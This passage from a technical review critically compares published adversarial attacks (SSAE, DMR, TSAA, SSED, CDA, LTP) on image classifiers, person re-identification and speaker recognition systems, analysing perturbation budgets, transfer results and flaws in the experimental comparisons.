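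SSAE took 18 to 23 milliseconds longer than AdvGAN on every classifier. Both times include running the classifier, so the difference comes from SSAE's slower generator. Even without the classifier, SSAE would therefore produce at most about 50 images a second in this set-up. Its second decoder may explain part of the extra time. Dropping the discriminator did not make SSAE faster than AdvGAN, since the attacker uses a discriminator only during training.

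Processing one image at a time also favours methods with few steps, because a graphics card is much more efficient when it handles many images at once. Xiao and colleagues reported a speed for AdvGAN more than a thousand times higher than the one measured here, though differences in image size and hardware can account for some of the gap. Gradient attacks can also run on batches, and *AdvSecureNet* (2024), a toolkit for adversarial attacks and defences, can spread the work over several graphics cards. The figures in the table are more relevant to an attacker who has to alter images one by one as they arrive than to one who has a large collection to process.

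Gradient attacks need more memory because they store the classifier's intermediate results for the backward pass. On ResNet18, PGD used 1,437 MiB, compared with 773 MiB for SSAE. The 6.5 GB for DenseNet121 is surprisingly high, since the stored results for a single 224 by 224 picture should take up a small fraction of that. The measurement may include memory that PyTorch, the software library used for the tests, had reserved but was not using.

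These figures exclude training. SSAE trains for 40 epochs for each classifier, while PGD and FGSM need no training.

### What a fair repeat would need

The attacks should make changes of the same measured size, since a shared setting of 0.1 produced changes from 0.001 to 22.5 grey levels. An experimenter can do this without retraining SSAE by multiplying its perturbations by a constant before adding them to the images. Testing every attack at root-mean-square changes of, say, 1, 2, 3 and 5 levels would give a curve of accuracy against size. On Imagenette, this would show whether SSAE lowers accuracy more than FGSM does for the same amount of change. The experimenter should also round all images to whole grey levels before testing them, as would happen if they were saved to an ordinary image file.

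PGD needs a per-pixel limit and steps large enough to reach it. The defaults in torchattacks, another attack library, are a limit of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255, so ten steps in the same direction would add up to 2.5 times the limit. Scaled to SSAE's budget, the limit would be 5.1/255 and each step about 1.3/255. With suitable settings, PGD's changes should use most of the budget, and PGD should beat FGSM on the same classifier. The published PGD figures for Imagenette fail both checks.

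A second version of PGD could use SSAE's angular loss, with a random start to avoid the zero gradient at the original image. SSAE differs from the gradient attacks both in its loss and in using a trained generator, and this version would separate the two effects. If PGD did better with the angular loss than with cross-entropy, SSAE's results would be partly due to its loss. The advertorch library already includes a gradient attack on a classifier's internal features, though it moves them towards another image's features instead of away from the original's.

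AdvGAN should be tested with the same per-pixel cap as SSAE and tuned loss weights, with several training runs per setting. If it still collapsed on ResNet18, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV2 in most runs, the case against the discriminator would be much stronger.

Judging image quality requires human viewers. *Multi-layer noise reshaping and perceptual optimization for effective adversarial attack of images* (2023) shows two adversarial images with almost the same PSNR, though one has much more visible noise. SSIM is not a safe substitute either, as illustrated by the smooth changes that AdvGAN probably made on CIFAR-10. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues raise the same concern about PSNR and SSIM for images that attackers reconstruct from private data.

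A suitable test would show viewers an original and its altered version in random order and ask which one was altered. With 500 choices, as in AdvGAN's realism test, guessing would usually be right between 46% and 54% of the time, so the test could detect all but slight differences. It should compare SSAE with its mask against SSAE without the mask but with a lower cap, and against a properly tuned PGD, with all three fooling the classifier equally often.

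## SSAE on person re-identification and on unseen models

Lu and colleagues also tested SSAE on person re-identification, the task of finding photographs of the same pedestrian taken by different cameras. A re-identification system computes a feature vector for each photograph, then ranks a gallery of stored photographs by how close their vectors are to that of a query photograph, closest first. The people it has to find are not in its training set.

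### Rank-1 accuracy and mean average precision

Rank-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the first photograph in the ranking shows the right person. It ignores everything further down, although on Market1501 a query has 14.8 correct photographs on average, according to *Person Re-identification Meets Image Search* (2015). Researchers therefore also report the mean average precision (mAP). *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) defines the average precision of one query as

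$$AP = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{N} P(k)\, m_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of correct photographs and $N$ the number of photographs in the ranking. $P(k)$ is the share of correct photographs among the first $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the photograph in position $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The mAP is the mean over all queries.

Suppose a query has three correct photographs, in positions 1, 3 and 6. The average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3, or 0.72. If they are in positions 1, 50 and 100, it falls to 0.36, but the query still counts as a success for rank-1 accuracy.

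### Why a loss without labels suits retrieval

An attack on a re-identification system has to change the query's features until photographs of other people rank above those of the right person. SSAE's angular loss can do this without modification. If all the stored vectors have the same length, the ranking depends only on their angles to the query. The system also has no final layer that could discard some of the feature changes.

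However, the loss has no target direction, so the query may turn the wrong way. For example, if features had only two components, the query could be at 0 degrees, another photograph of the same person at 10 degrees and a stranger at 60. Turning the query to 50 degrees ranks the stranger first, but turning it to −50 degrees leaves the right person first. The attack works better with a large gallery, which is more likely to have strangers in whatever direction the query turns.

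Attacks on retrieval features predate SSAE. *Query Attack via Opposite-Direction Feature* (2018) describes a gradient attack on these features that lowered ranking accuracy on Market1501 more than attacks designed for classifiers did. The Self Metric Attack in *Vulnerability of Person Re-Identification Models to Metric Adversarial Attacks* (2020) needs only the image it changes. SSAE's contribution is to train a generator with a loss that targets these features.

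### Deep Mis-Ranking

The main rival in these tests is Deep Mis-Ranking (DMR), the generator from *Transferable, Controllable, and Inconspicuous Adversarial Attacks on Person Re-identification With Deep Mis-Ranking*. Unlike SSAE, DMR needs to know who is in each training photograph. For a perturbed photograph $x'$, with $p_i$ for other photographs of the same person in the batch and $n_j$ for photographs of other people, its mis-ranking loss is

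$$\max\Big(0,\; \max_j \|T(x') - T(n_j)\|^2 - \min_i \|T(x') - T(p_i)\|^2 + \Delta\Big)$$

The loss reaches zero only when the least similar stranger is closer to the query than the most similar photograph of the right person, by at least a margin $\Delta$. For example, if the squared distances from the query are 1 and 2 to photographs of the same person and 4 and 9 to strangers, and $\Delta$ is 0.5, the loss is 9 − 1 + 0.5 = 8.5.

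DMR adds a classification loss over the people in the training set, a GAN loss and a penalty for low MS-SSIM. On AlignedReID, a system that matches body parts separately, rank-1 accuracy is 91.8% without an attack. A version of DMR with a standard classification loss lowered it to 28.5%, one with the mis-ranking loss to 4.5%, and the full attack to 1.4%. Classification attacks can therefore work on this task, although *Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (2024) calls them inapplicable, but a loss on distances between features clearly works better. Another way to adapt a classification attack is to use the system's predicted labels in place of the true ones, as in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025).

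The discriminator in DMR is also part of the attack, since its output helps select which pixels to change. This may be why replacing it with PatchGAN weakened the attack so much. With a budget of 40 levels, AlignedReID's rank-1 accuracy was 0.0% with DMR's own discriminator and 48.3% with PatchGAN. The DMR paper does not test the attack without a discriminator.

### SSAE and DMR on the same systems

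The table shows rank-1 accuracy and SSIM on Market1501. IDE is a plain system built on ResNet50, and Mudeep is built on Inception v3. PCB also compares body parts, and HACNN uses attention to weight parts of the picture. The last three systems were also trained on images made by GANs.

| System | No attack | PGD | DMR | SSAE | SSIM, DMR | SSIM, SSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDE | 83.1% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 2.1% | 0.69 | 0.92 |
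| Mudeep | 73.0% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| AlignedReID | 91.8% | 10.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| PCB | 88.6% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 9.2% | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| HACNN | 90.6% | 6.1% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| CamStyle-Era | 86.6% | 15.4% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| HHL | 82.3% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 1.5% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| SPGAN | 84.3% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 0.94 |

SSAE reduced rank-1 accuracy more on four of the eight systems, and DMR on the other four. On CUHK03, a second set of pedestrian photographs, DMR reduced it more on all five systems tested, but the differences were small. Rank-1 accuracy fell to between 0.6% and 2.6% under SSAE and to between 0.1% and 1.4% under DMR.

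Lu and colleagues' mAP figures for CUHK03 make DMR look weaker than it was. Of the 15 figures they give for GAP, PGD and DMR, 14 match the rank-5 accuracies in the DMR paper, which measure the share of queries with a correct photograph among the first five results. With the DMR paper's mAP values, DMR is ahead of SSAE on four systems and level with it on IDE. In Lu and colleagues' table, SSAE is ahead of DMR on AlignedReID and level with it on Mudeep.

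### DMR changed the images three times as much

The two attacks did not use the same perturbation budget, although Lu and colleagues describe the comparison as fair because they attacked the same systems, with the same weights, on the same datasets. The DMR paper limits changes to 16 levels per pixel. After the PSNR correction used for the classification tests, DMR's root-mean-square change on IDE is 14.6 levels, just within that limit, and SSAE's is 4.5. Over all 13 tests, DMR's changes were 2.7 to 3.9 times as large as SSAE's.

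The comparison therefore understates SSAE's strength, because SSAE did about as well as DMR on Market1501 while changing the images about a third as much. With DMR's budget reduced from 16 levels to 10, AlignedReID kept 24.4% rank-1 accuracy, whereas SSAE reduced it to 0.9% with a change of only 4.2 levels. This is good evidence that SSAE uses a small budget more effectively on AlignedReID, but the DMR paper does not test a smaller budget on the four Market1501 systems where DMR did better.

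The unequal budgets also undermine the claim about visual quality, which Lu and colleagues call the most important advantage of their method. In the pedestrian images they show, the noise from DMR is much more obvious than the noise from SSAE, and they suggest that unstable GAN training may be the reason. A simpler explanation is that DMR's changes to the images are three times as large. By the earlier approximation for SSIM, DMR's perturbations on Market1501 would score 0.93 to 0.96 if they were scaled down to the size of SSAE's. SSAE scored 0.92 to 0.97, so neither its mask nor the lack of a discriminator brought a noticeable gain in SSIM.

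PGD's results are also hard to interpret. SSAE reduced rank-1 accuracy further than PGD did on six of the eight Market1501 systems, even though PGD had the larger budget, 16 levels, in the DMR paper that its figures come from. A well-run PGD attack on the features should have won easily. If PGD used a classification loss here, that would explain much of its weakness.

One of DMR's own tests also raises doubts about how much a mask can gain by choosing the right pixels. Random noise within a budget of 40 levels lowered AlignedReID's rank-1 accuracy to 51.1% when it fell on random pixels and to 50.7% when it fell on pixels that DMR had selected. DMR's own perturbation on selected pixels lowered it to 39.7%. The DMR paper concludes that the attack finds sensitive locations, but the pattern of the perturbation mattered far more than the location. (With another kind of noise, the selected pixels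 helped by 2.5 points.)

### Transfer to other classifiers

To test transfer, Lu and colleagues trained SSAE against ResNet18 on Imagenette and ran the finished images through the other four classifiers:

| Classifier | No attack | SSAE trained against ResNet18 | SSAE trained against the classifier itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 91.1% | 48.9% | 8.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 86.3% | 49.0% | 19.2% |
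| GoogLeNet | 90.4% | 31.7% | 12.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.7% | 17.6% | 10.7% |

The attack transferred to all four models, and on MobileNetV2 it was nearly as strong as a direct attack. EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet121 still labelled about half the images correctly. Lu and colleagues argue that a system with 50% accuracy has failed in practice, and that claim is reasonable for a task with ten classes and a clean accuracy near 90%.

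The results do not show that SSAE transfers better than other attacks, because the transfer tables contain no gradient attack and no other generator. FGSM would have been the easiest to add, since the white-box tests already used FGSM images made against ResNet18, and these only needed to be run through the other classifiers. FGSM would also have been a strong baseline, since it transferred much better than its ten-step version in the 2026 benchmark.

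All five classifiers also learned from the same Imagenette photographs. An attacker in the real world may not have the unseen model's training data.

### Transfer to other pedestrian datasets

The re-identification tests are harder in this respect. SSAE trained on one dataset and then attacked a system that had learned from the other, sometimes with a different architecture as well. These are the rank-1 results:

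| SSAE trained against | Tested on | No attack | Transfer attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mudeep, Market1501 | Mudeep, CUHK03 | 32.1% | 26.3% | 0.6% |
| PCB, Market1501 | Mudeep, CUHK03 | 32.1% | 19.7% | 0.6% |
| PCB, Market1501 | PCB, CUHK03 | 50.6% | 18.7% | 2.6% |
| HACNN, Market1501 | AlignedReID, CUHK03 | 61.5% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Mudeep, CUHK03 | Mudeep, Market1501 | 73.0% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
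| Mudeep, CUHK03 | PCB, Market1501 | 88.6% | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| PCB, CUHK03 | PCB, Market1501 | 88.6% | 35.1% | 9.2% |
| AlignedReID, CUHK03 | HACNN, Market1501 | 90.6% | 45.4% | 5.5% |

The results vary widely. In the first row, rank-1 accuracy fell by less than 6 points, but mAP fell from 30.1% to 15.8%, so the attack did more damage further down the ranking than at the top.

In two tests, the transfer attack was stronger than the direct one. Both used the generator trained against Mudeep on CUHK03. That generator lowered PCB's rank-1 accuracy on Market1501 to 1.0%, while one trained directly against PCB on Market1501 lowered it only to 9.2%. The direct training runs may have fallen well short of what SSAE can achieve, or there may have been an error in the test. Lu and colleagues do not discuss these results or report PSNR for the transfer tests, which would show whether the perturbations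 were unusually large.

They remark that the attack worked better when both the architecture and the dataset changed than when only the dataset did. The table has two comparisons that hold the target fixed, one with Mudeep on CUHK03 and one with PCB on Market1501, and in both the generator trained against the other architecture was stronger. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and the second comparison depends on the suspicious Mudeep generator. Two pairs with one run each are too few to conclude that changing the architecture helps.

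The DMR paper has transfer tests of its own, but they use different pairs of systems and the larger budget. A fairer comparison of transfer is possible, as Bian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion*, demonstrated. They retrained several attacks against IDE on a third dataset, DukeMTMC, with a budget of 8 levels for all of them. SSAE was not included, but DMR and GAP were:

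| What was new to the attack | Mean mAP, no attack | GAP | DMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture (eight systems) | 65.0% | 23.9% | 17.5% |
| Dataset (three datasets) | 56.6% | 7.1% | 17.7% |
| Both (eight systems) | 76.7% | 51.6% | 43.1% |

DMR transferred better to new architectures and GAP to new datasets, so neither generator transferred better in every test. The table also shows that the systems kept far more of their precision when both the architecture and the dataset changed than when only one did.

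### From objects to pedestrians and back

Lu and colleagues also tested SSAE on a task it had not been trained for, which is technically easy because the generator consists of convolutions and so accepts images of any size. A generator trained against ResNet18 on Imagenette lowered IDE's mAP on Market1501 from 63.30% to 38.57%. A generator trained against IDE on pedestrian images lowered ResNet18's accuracy on Imagenette from 93.96% to 43.11%.

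The second result is more striking because the attacker used no object photographs and no object classifier, yet ResNet18 mislabelled more than half of the images it had previously classified correctly. However, IDE and ResNet18 are related. IDE is built on ResNet50, a larger version of ResNet18, and re-identification systems usually start from a network trained on ImageNet, of which Imagenette is a subset. Testing the pedestrian generator on EfficientNet-B0 would show whether the attack also works without the shared architecture.

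Lu and colleagues consider the cross-task setting impractical because, they argue, an attacker always knows the target system's task. But an attacker who knows the task may still lack a suitable surrogate or training photographs, and could then use a generator trained for another task.

Neither direction includes a comparison with random noise of the same size. Noise within a 40-level budget had lowered AlignedReID's rank-1 accuracy by about 40 points. Noise at SSAE's roughly 5 levels would probably lower accuracy much less, but without that comparison it is unclear how much of the 25-point fall in IDE's mAP came from what the generator had learned.

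## Learned masks in two other attacks: sparse image changes and speaker recognition

Like SSAE, two other attacks use a generator with one decoder for the size of the change and another for its location. One, an attack on image classifiers from the same year, uses a mask that either fully applies or fully blocks the change at each pixel. In the other, Yao and colleagues applied SSAE's kind of mask to speech. Several experiments on these attacks and their successors remove the mask or restrict what it can select, which fills some of the gaps in the SSAE paper.

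### A mask that switches pixels on or off

In *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, He, Wang and colleagues (2021) try to fool classifiers by changing as few pixels as possible. Their attack, TSAA, can change each selected pixel by a lot, up to 255 levels in one setting. They measure sparsity by the share of pixels that change, so a lower figure means a sparser attack.

Like SSAE, TSAA has one encoder and two decoders. The amplitude decoder outputs three colour values per pixel, which the attacker scales to the budget. The position decoder outputs one score from 0 to 1 per pixel. The attacker sets scores above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0, then multiplies the two outputs.

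The rounding makes training difficult. Scores of 0.40 and 0.41 both become 0, so a slightly higher score doesn't change the loss, and the position decoder gets no gradient. During training, He and colleagues therefore round each score with a probability of one half, and only the unrounded scores pass on a gradient. Suppose a pixel has an amplitude of +200 levels and a score of 0.7. It changes by 200 levels in about half of the training steps and by 140 in the others, when the gradient shows whether a higher score would help the attack. After training, the attacker rounds every score, so the change is always 200.

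The main loss compares the classifier's score for the true label with its highest score for a wrong label, much as AdvGAN's does. A second loss adds up the mask values, whereas SSAE takes their Frobenius norm. A third penalises the distance between the scores and their rounded versions.

Without rounding during training, the success rate on the surrogate fell from 61.2% to 19.9% at almost the same sparsity, presumably because the generator relied on faint changes that the final rounding removed. The separate position decoder was necessary for sparsity. When He and colleagues removed it and penalised the perturbation directly, 82.9% of the pixels still changed, because that penalty makes many changes small without making them zero.

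### TSAA against per-image sparse attacks

The table shows results on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with Inception v3 as the surrogate and changes of up to 255 levels. PGD0 is a version of PGD that changes a fixed number of pixels. SparseFool and GreedyFool also search each image separately for the pixels to change.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Seconds per image | Inception v3 (surrogate) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
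|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 0.56% | 62.2 | 56.5% | 22.0% | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| SparseFool | 0.52% | 8.8 | 100% | 11.8% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| GreedyFool | 0.67% | 63.1 | 100% | 15.1% | 26.4% | 11.9% |
| TSAA | 0.46% | 0.006 | 61.2% | 63.8% | 85.9% | 46.2% |

TSAA changed about 410 of the 89,401 pixels in each image. It was much weaker than SparseFool and GreedyFool against the surrogate model but far stronger against the unseen models. The timing excludes training, which used the whole ImageNet training set.

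Oddly, TSAA fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled the network it was trained against. A few hundred extreme speckles may confuse VGG-16 regardless of their pattern. He and colleagues did not test random speckles for comparison.

With a limit of 10 levels, TSAA had to change 14.5% of the pixels, and it fooled the three unseen networks on 29% to 50% of the images, while no rival exceeded 13%. The exception was the attack on Inception v3 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, where TSAA succeeded on 9.2% of the images and GreedyFool on 12.4%. Targeted attacks transferred poorly. For the labels "vulture" and "bubble", with changes of up to 255 levels, TSAA succeeded on about 35% of the images against the surrogate but at most 10.4% against any unseen network.

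Much of TSAA's transfer comes from training on many images. He et al. also trained a separate generator for each test image, with the same two decoders. The success rate on the surrogate rose to 87.1%, but on DenseNet-161 it fell from 46.2% to 23.3%. That is still about twice GreedyFool's rate, so the network design or the loss must also contribute.

The sparsity figures are averages, and some images have many more changed pixels than others. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, retested TSAA with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a limit of 10 levels and about 10% of pixels changed on average. Only 37% of its perturbations changed 10% of the pixels or fewer. When they counted the rest as failures, TSAA's mean success rate on ten unseen networks was 6.4%, compared with 12.8% for PGD0 and 13.6% for a newer per-image attack.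 This count is somewhat harsh, because an attacker could keep only the highest-scoring pixels to meet the limit, but Song and Jung did not try that.

### SSAE's mask applied to speech

A speaker identification system turns a recording into a feature vector and compares it with those of enrolled speakers. The speaker is always enrolled in the closed-set task but may not be in the open-set task. Yao and colleagues attack both tasks with the symmetric saliency-based encoder-decoder (SSED), which is designed to make the system mistake one person's recording for that of a chosen other person.

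SSED works on the waveform, a series of sound pressure measurements. For each measurement, one decoder outputs a perturbation value and the other outputs a mask value. The mask is meant to select the moments that matter most to the system's decision. SSED keeps the angular loss, but because that loss has no target, imitating a chosen speaker also requires a loss that depends on that speaker's identity.

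Yao and colleagues report a targeted success rate of over 97% on both tasks, with a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of over 39 dB. At 39 dB, the perturbation's typical amplitude is about a ninetieth of the speech's. As a measure of audio quality, SNR has the same weakness as PSNR. Noise in a pause counts as much as equal noise under a loud vowel, although listeners would notice the noise in the pause more easily.

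*On the Generation and Removal of Speaker Adversarial Perturbation for Voice-Privacy Protection* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses SSED to hide speakers from recognition software and tests whether the attack transfers to an unseen system. This version is untargeted and relies on the angular loss to disguise the voice. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Averaged over four groups of 20 speakers, it rose from 1.5% to 16.5% on the surrogate and from 1.7% to 11.7% on the unseen system. The attack transferred, though both systems still recognised most speakers.

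The perturbation also lowered speech quality. The score from PESQ, a formula that estimates how listeners would rate speech, fell from the maximum of 4.50 to 3.67, and the speech recogniser Whisper got 6.9% of the words wrong instead of 4.1%. The SNR was 32.4 dB, lower than Yao and colleagues had reported. Guo and colleagues trained the generator together with a second network that removes the perturbation, which may have affected both strength and quality. They did not test a version without the mask.

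### Soft and binary masks

A soft mask like SSAE's can fade a change out gradually, while a binary mask keeps each selected change at full strength. Saving the image as an ordinary file reduces this difference because it rounds pixel values to whole levels. If changes are capped at about 5 levels, a soft mask value below 0.1 leaves a change of less than half a level, which rounding removes.

A binary mask can leave almost all of a picture untouched and still change it more than SSAE does by the usual measures. If TSAA moves 0.46% of the pixels by 128 levels each, the root-mean-square change is 8.7 levels, compared with at most 5 for SSAE. He and colleagues accept that their perturbations are visible and argue only that the changes don't alter what the picture shows. The share of pixels changed is therefore a poor guide to how visible the changes are, unless the limit on how far each pixel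 can move is also low.

Neither attack's published tests compare a soft mask with a binary one in an otherwise identical generator. Such a test would also need equal root-mean-square changes, since the two masks would otherwise produce perturbations of different sizes.

### Whether a mask makes the attack stronger

He and colleagues compared TSAA with GAP, which changes nearly every pixel. With a limit of 10 levels and Inception v3 as the surrogate, TSAA changed only 39% of the pixels but had a higher success rate on all four networks, for example 76.8% against 72.1% on DenseNet-161. The two generators also have different losses, so the mask may not explain the higher success rates. TSAA without its sparsity penalty would have been a better comparison. He and colleagues trained that version and found it changed every pixel, but they did not report its success rate.

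Chang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *STAA-Net*, applied TSAA's binary mask to speech emotion recognition and did report success rates without it. Removing the position branch meant that every value in the waveform changed, instead of 6% to 13% of them. These are the results on their test set:

| Surrogate | Recogniser under attack | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emo18 | Emo18 | 78.5% | 82.4% |
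| Emo18 | Zhao19 | 53.6% | 83.8% |
| Emo18 | wav2vec 2.0 | 41.3% | 53.3% |
| Emo18 | WavLM | 28.4% | 25.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Emo18 | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Zhao19 | 82.4% | 81.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | wav2vec 2.0 | 76.1% | 83.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | WavLM | 52.1% | 60.9% |

The attack was stronger without the mask in six of the eight cases. With Emo18 as the surrogate, the results were unstable. The mask raised success on WavLM from 17.4% to 54.3% on the validation set but made little difference on the test set. With wav2vec 2.0, the mask lowered success on WavLM on both sets.

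Here the mask mainly made the perturbation smaller, but it also weakened the attack somewhat. The SNR figures don't reflect the smaller perturbation because Chang and colleagues compute SNR from the peaks of the speech and the perturbation, regardless of how many values change. For Emo18, the SNR on the test set was 17.5 dB with the mask and 17.6 dB without it. If SNR were computed from average power and the changes were of similar size, changing only a sixteenth of the values would have raised it by about 12 dB.

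It's also doubtful that this mask selected informative moments. With Emo18, the share of changed values was 12.50% on the validation set and 6.25% on the test set, exactly one in eight and one in sixteen. Such exact fractions look more like a regular pattern left by the decoder's upsampling than a response to the speech.

Song and Jung provide better evidence that a mask can select useful locations. They studied GPG, a successor to TSAA that trains the amplitudes to resemble perturbations from PGD. After each pass through the training data, they switched the pixels that the mask had just dropped back on at their current amplitudes. This raised the success rate on ten unseen networks by 6 to 9 points, compared with only 1 to 2 points for the same number of random pixels.

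The gap may overstate how much the pixel locations matter. The amplitude decoder gets little or no gradient from pixels that the mask switches off, so the restored pixels probably had better-trained amplitudes than the random ones. Giving both groups amplitudes from the same gradient attack would separate the effect of location from that of amplitude.

### Masks fitted to one surrogate

A sparse mask can keep the changes that the surrogate is sensitive to and drop others that would have fooled a different network. Results from He and colleagues fit this explanation. When they reduced the share of pixels that TSAA changed from 39% to 28%, with a limit of 10 levels, success fell by only 1.2 points on the surrogate, Inception v3, but by 15 to 22 points on the three unseen networks.

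Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* that TSAA's masks look very different depending on the surrogate. To make the masks more alike, their attack, EGS-TSSA, steers them towards regions that matter for classification. It divides the image into small blocks, ranks them with a method based on Grad-CAM and favours the top 60%. With a limit of 10 levels, mean success on unseen networks rose from 41.6% to 48.0% with Inception v3 as the surrogate and from 33.3% to 39.1% with ResNet-50. However, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, success on DenseNet-161 fell from 51.2% to 44.9%. Ming and colleagues also trained in two stages, the first without a sparsity penalty, so part of the gain may come from this schedule.

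The ranking still comes from the surrogate, and Song and Jung found that this can hold the attack back. They improved TSAA's training with density feedback, which raises the weight of the sparsity penalty when the mask selects more than 10% of the pixels and lowers it when the mask selects fewer. They then tested the restriction with and without feedback:

| Attack, trained against ResNet-50 | Pixels changed | Five unseen convolutional networks | Five unseen transformers |
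|---|---|---|---|
| TSAA | 10.9% | 25.2% | 7.5% |
| TSAA with restricted regions | 10.2% | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| TSAA with feedback | 10.0% | 40.8% | 12.7% |
| TSAA with both | 10.9% | 29.5% | 8.5% |

The restriction helped the original TSAA but removed most of the gain from feedback, even though the restricted version changed slightly more pixels. Feedback raised the success rate on Wide ResNet-50, which is closely related to the surrogate, from 32.3% to 75.3%, but slightly lowered it on Inception v3 and VGG-16.

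Song and Jung then tested all the pixels that the restricted generator proposed, including those the restriction would normally remove, and again switched recently dropped pixels back on. These proposals fooled the unseen networks on 25.4% of the images with feedback and 22.4% without it. With only the pixels inside the allowed regions, the rates were 16.7% with feedback and 17.2% without it. Feedback therefore improved the attack only through pixels outside the regions that the surrogate marked as important.

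## Generators trained to transfer: CDA, LTP and BIA

Even without a mask, a generator can fit its surrogate too closely, because it is usually trained against only one classifier. Three generators published between 2019 and 2022 use losses meant to prevent this. CDA's loss compares the classifier's scores for the clean and changed images, while LTP and BIA disrupt features in the classifier's middle layers. Like ATN's auto-encoders, all three output a complete image, which is then clipped so that no pixel changes by more than the budget. Their generator networks are nearly the same, so comparing their results mostly compares their losses.

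### CDA's relativistic loss

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) introduced the cross-domain attack (CDA) in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. A domain is a kind of image, such as photographs or chest X-rays. The researchers wanted a generator trained on paintings or comics to fool classifiers of photographs.

Cross-entropy depends only on the classifier's scores for the changed image. CDA's relativistic loss depends on how much each score has moved. If $a_k$ is the score for label $k$ on the clean image, $a'_k$ the score on the changed image, and $y$ the label of the clean image, the loss is

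$$\mathcal{L}_{rel} = -\log \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}$$

The generator maximises this loss by lowering the score for $y$ relative to the other scores. The classifier's own prediction can serve as $y$, so the training images need no labels.

The relativistic loss helps most at the start of training. Suppose a classifier with two labels scores an image 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Before the attack changes anything, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the "cat" score has a size of only about 0.05, because the classifier is confident. The relativistic loss uses the differences between the adversarial and clean scores, which are both zero at this point, so the labels are tied and the gradient is 0.5, about ten times as large. With 1,000 labels it would be 0.999. Once the attack has swapped the two scores, the gradients are nearly equal, at 0.95 for cross-entropy and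 0.998 for the relativistic loss.

Naseer and colleagues also conjecture that the comparison teaches the generator a contrast that doesn't depend on the domain. In their test, they trained generators on paintings with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Replacing cross-entropy with the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on four unseen classifiers by 7 to 9 percentage points. On DenseNet-121, for example, it rose from 66.5% to 75.2%.

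The CDA paper calls the surrogate classifier a "discriminator", and Wang and colleagues, who list CDA as CDTP, describe it as a pre-trained discriminator. It is an ordinary classifier with frozen weights, so CDA worked without a GAN discriminator two years before SSAE.

### Paintings, comics and X-rays

Naseer and colleagues trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or the 1.2 million photographs in the ImageNet training set. These are the 2019 fooling rates on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 10 levels:

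| Surrogate | Unseen classifier | Trained on paintings | Trained on comics | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 47.9% | 58.2% | 52.6% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 87.0% | 88.9% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 85.9% | 88.8% | 93.3% |

The choice of surrogate mattered much more than the choice of training images. VGG-16 was a poor surrogate for ResNet-152. With that pairing, CDA did worse than the universal perturbation from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' algorithm, which reached 63.4%.

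In these tests the surrogate was still trained on ImageNet photographs. A harder test used ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, as the surrogate. With a budget of 10, the generator trained on comics fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 33.7% of the photographs, and the one trained on X-rays fooled it on 22.0%. Gaussian noise alone fooled it on 18.1%, only about four points less than the X-ray generator.

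The paper's conclusion gives much higher success rates for this setting, about 88% for X-rays and 72% for comics. Those figures use a budget of 32 levels, twice the common limit. At that budget, noise alone changed the label of 61.1% of the images on VGG-19, the network used for the 88% figure.

### LTP's distance between middle-layer features

Nakka and Salzmann (2021) argue in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* that a loss on the final scores makes a generator overfit, because it ties the attack to one classifier's boundaries between classes. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) also note in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* that these boundaries differ between models.

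Nakka and Salzmann's attack, LTP, ignores the final scores. It runs both images through the frozen classifier up to a middle layer $l$ and maximises the squared distance between the two sets of features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{feat} = \|f_l(x) - f_l(x')\|_F^2$$

The features at this point form a stack of maps, one per filter. Each filter responds to a particular pattern, and its map records how strongly the pattern appears at each position. The loss adds up the squared changes over all filters and positions.

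Nakka and Salzmann justified their choice of layer by generating images that strongly activate individual filters in several networks. Filters near the input responded to edges and colours, while filters near the output responded to objects, which depend on the network's task. Middle filters responded to textures and looked similar across architectures and tasks. Early filters are also similar across networks, but the generator needed a larger perturbation to disrupt them.

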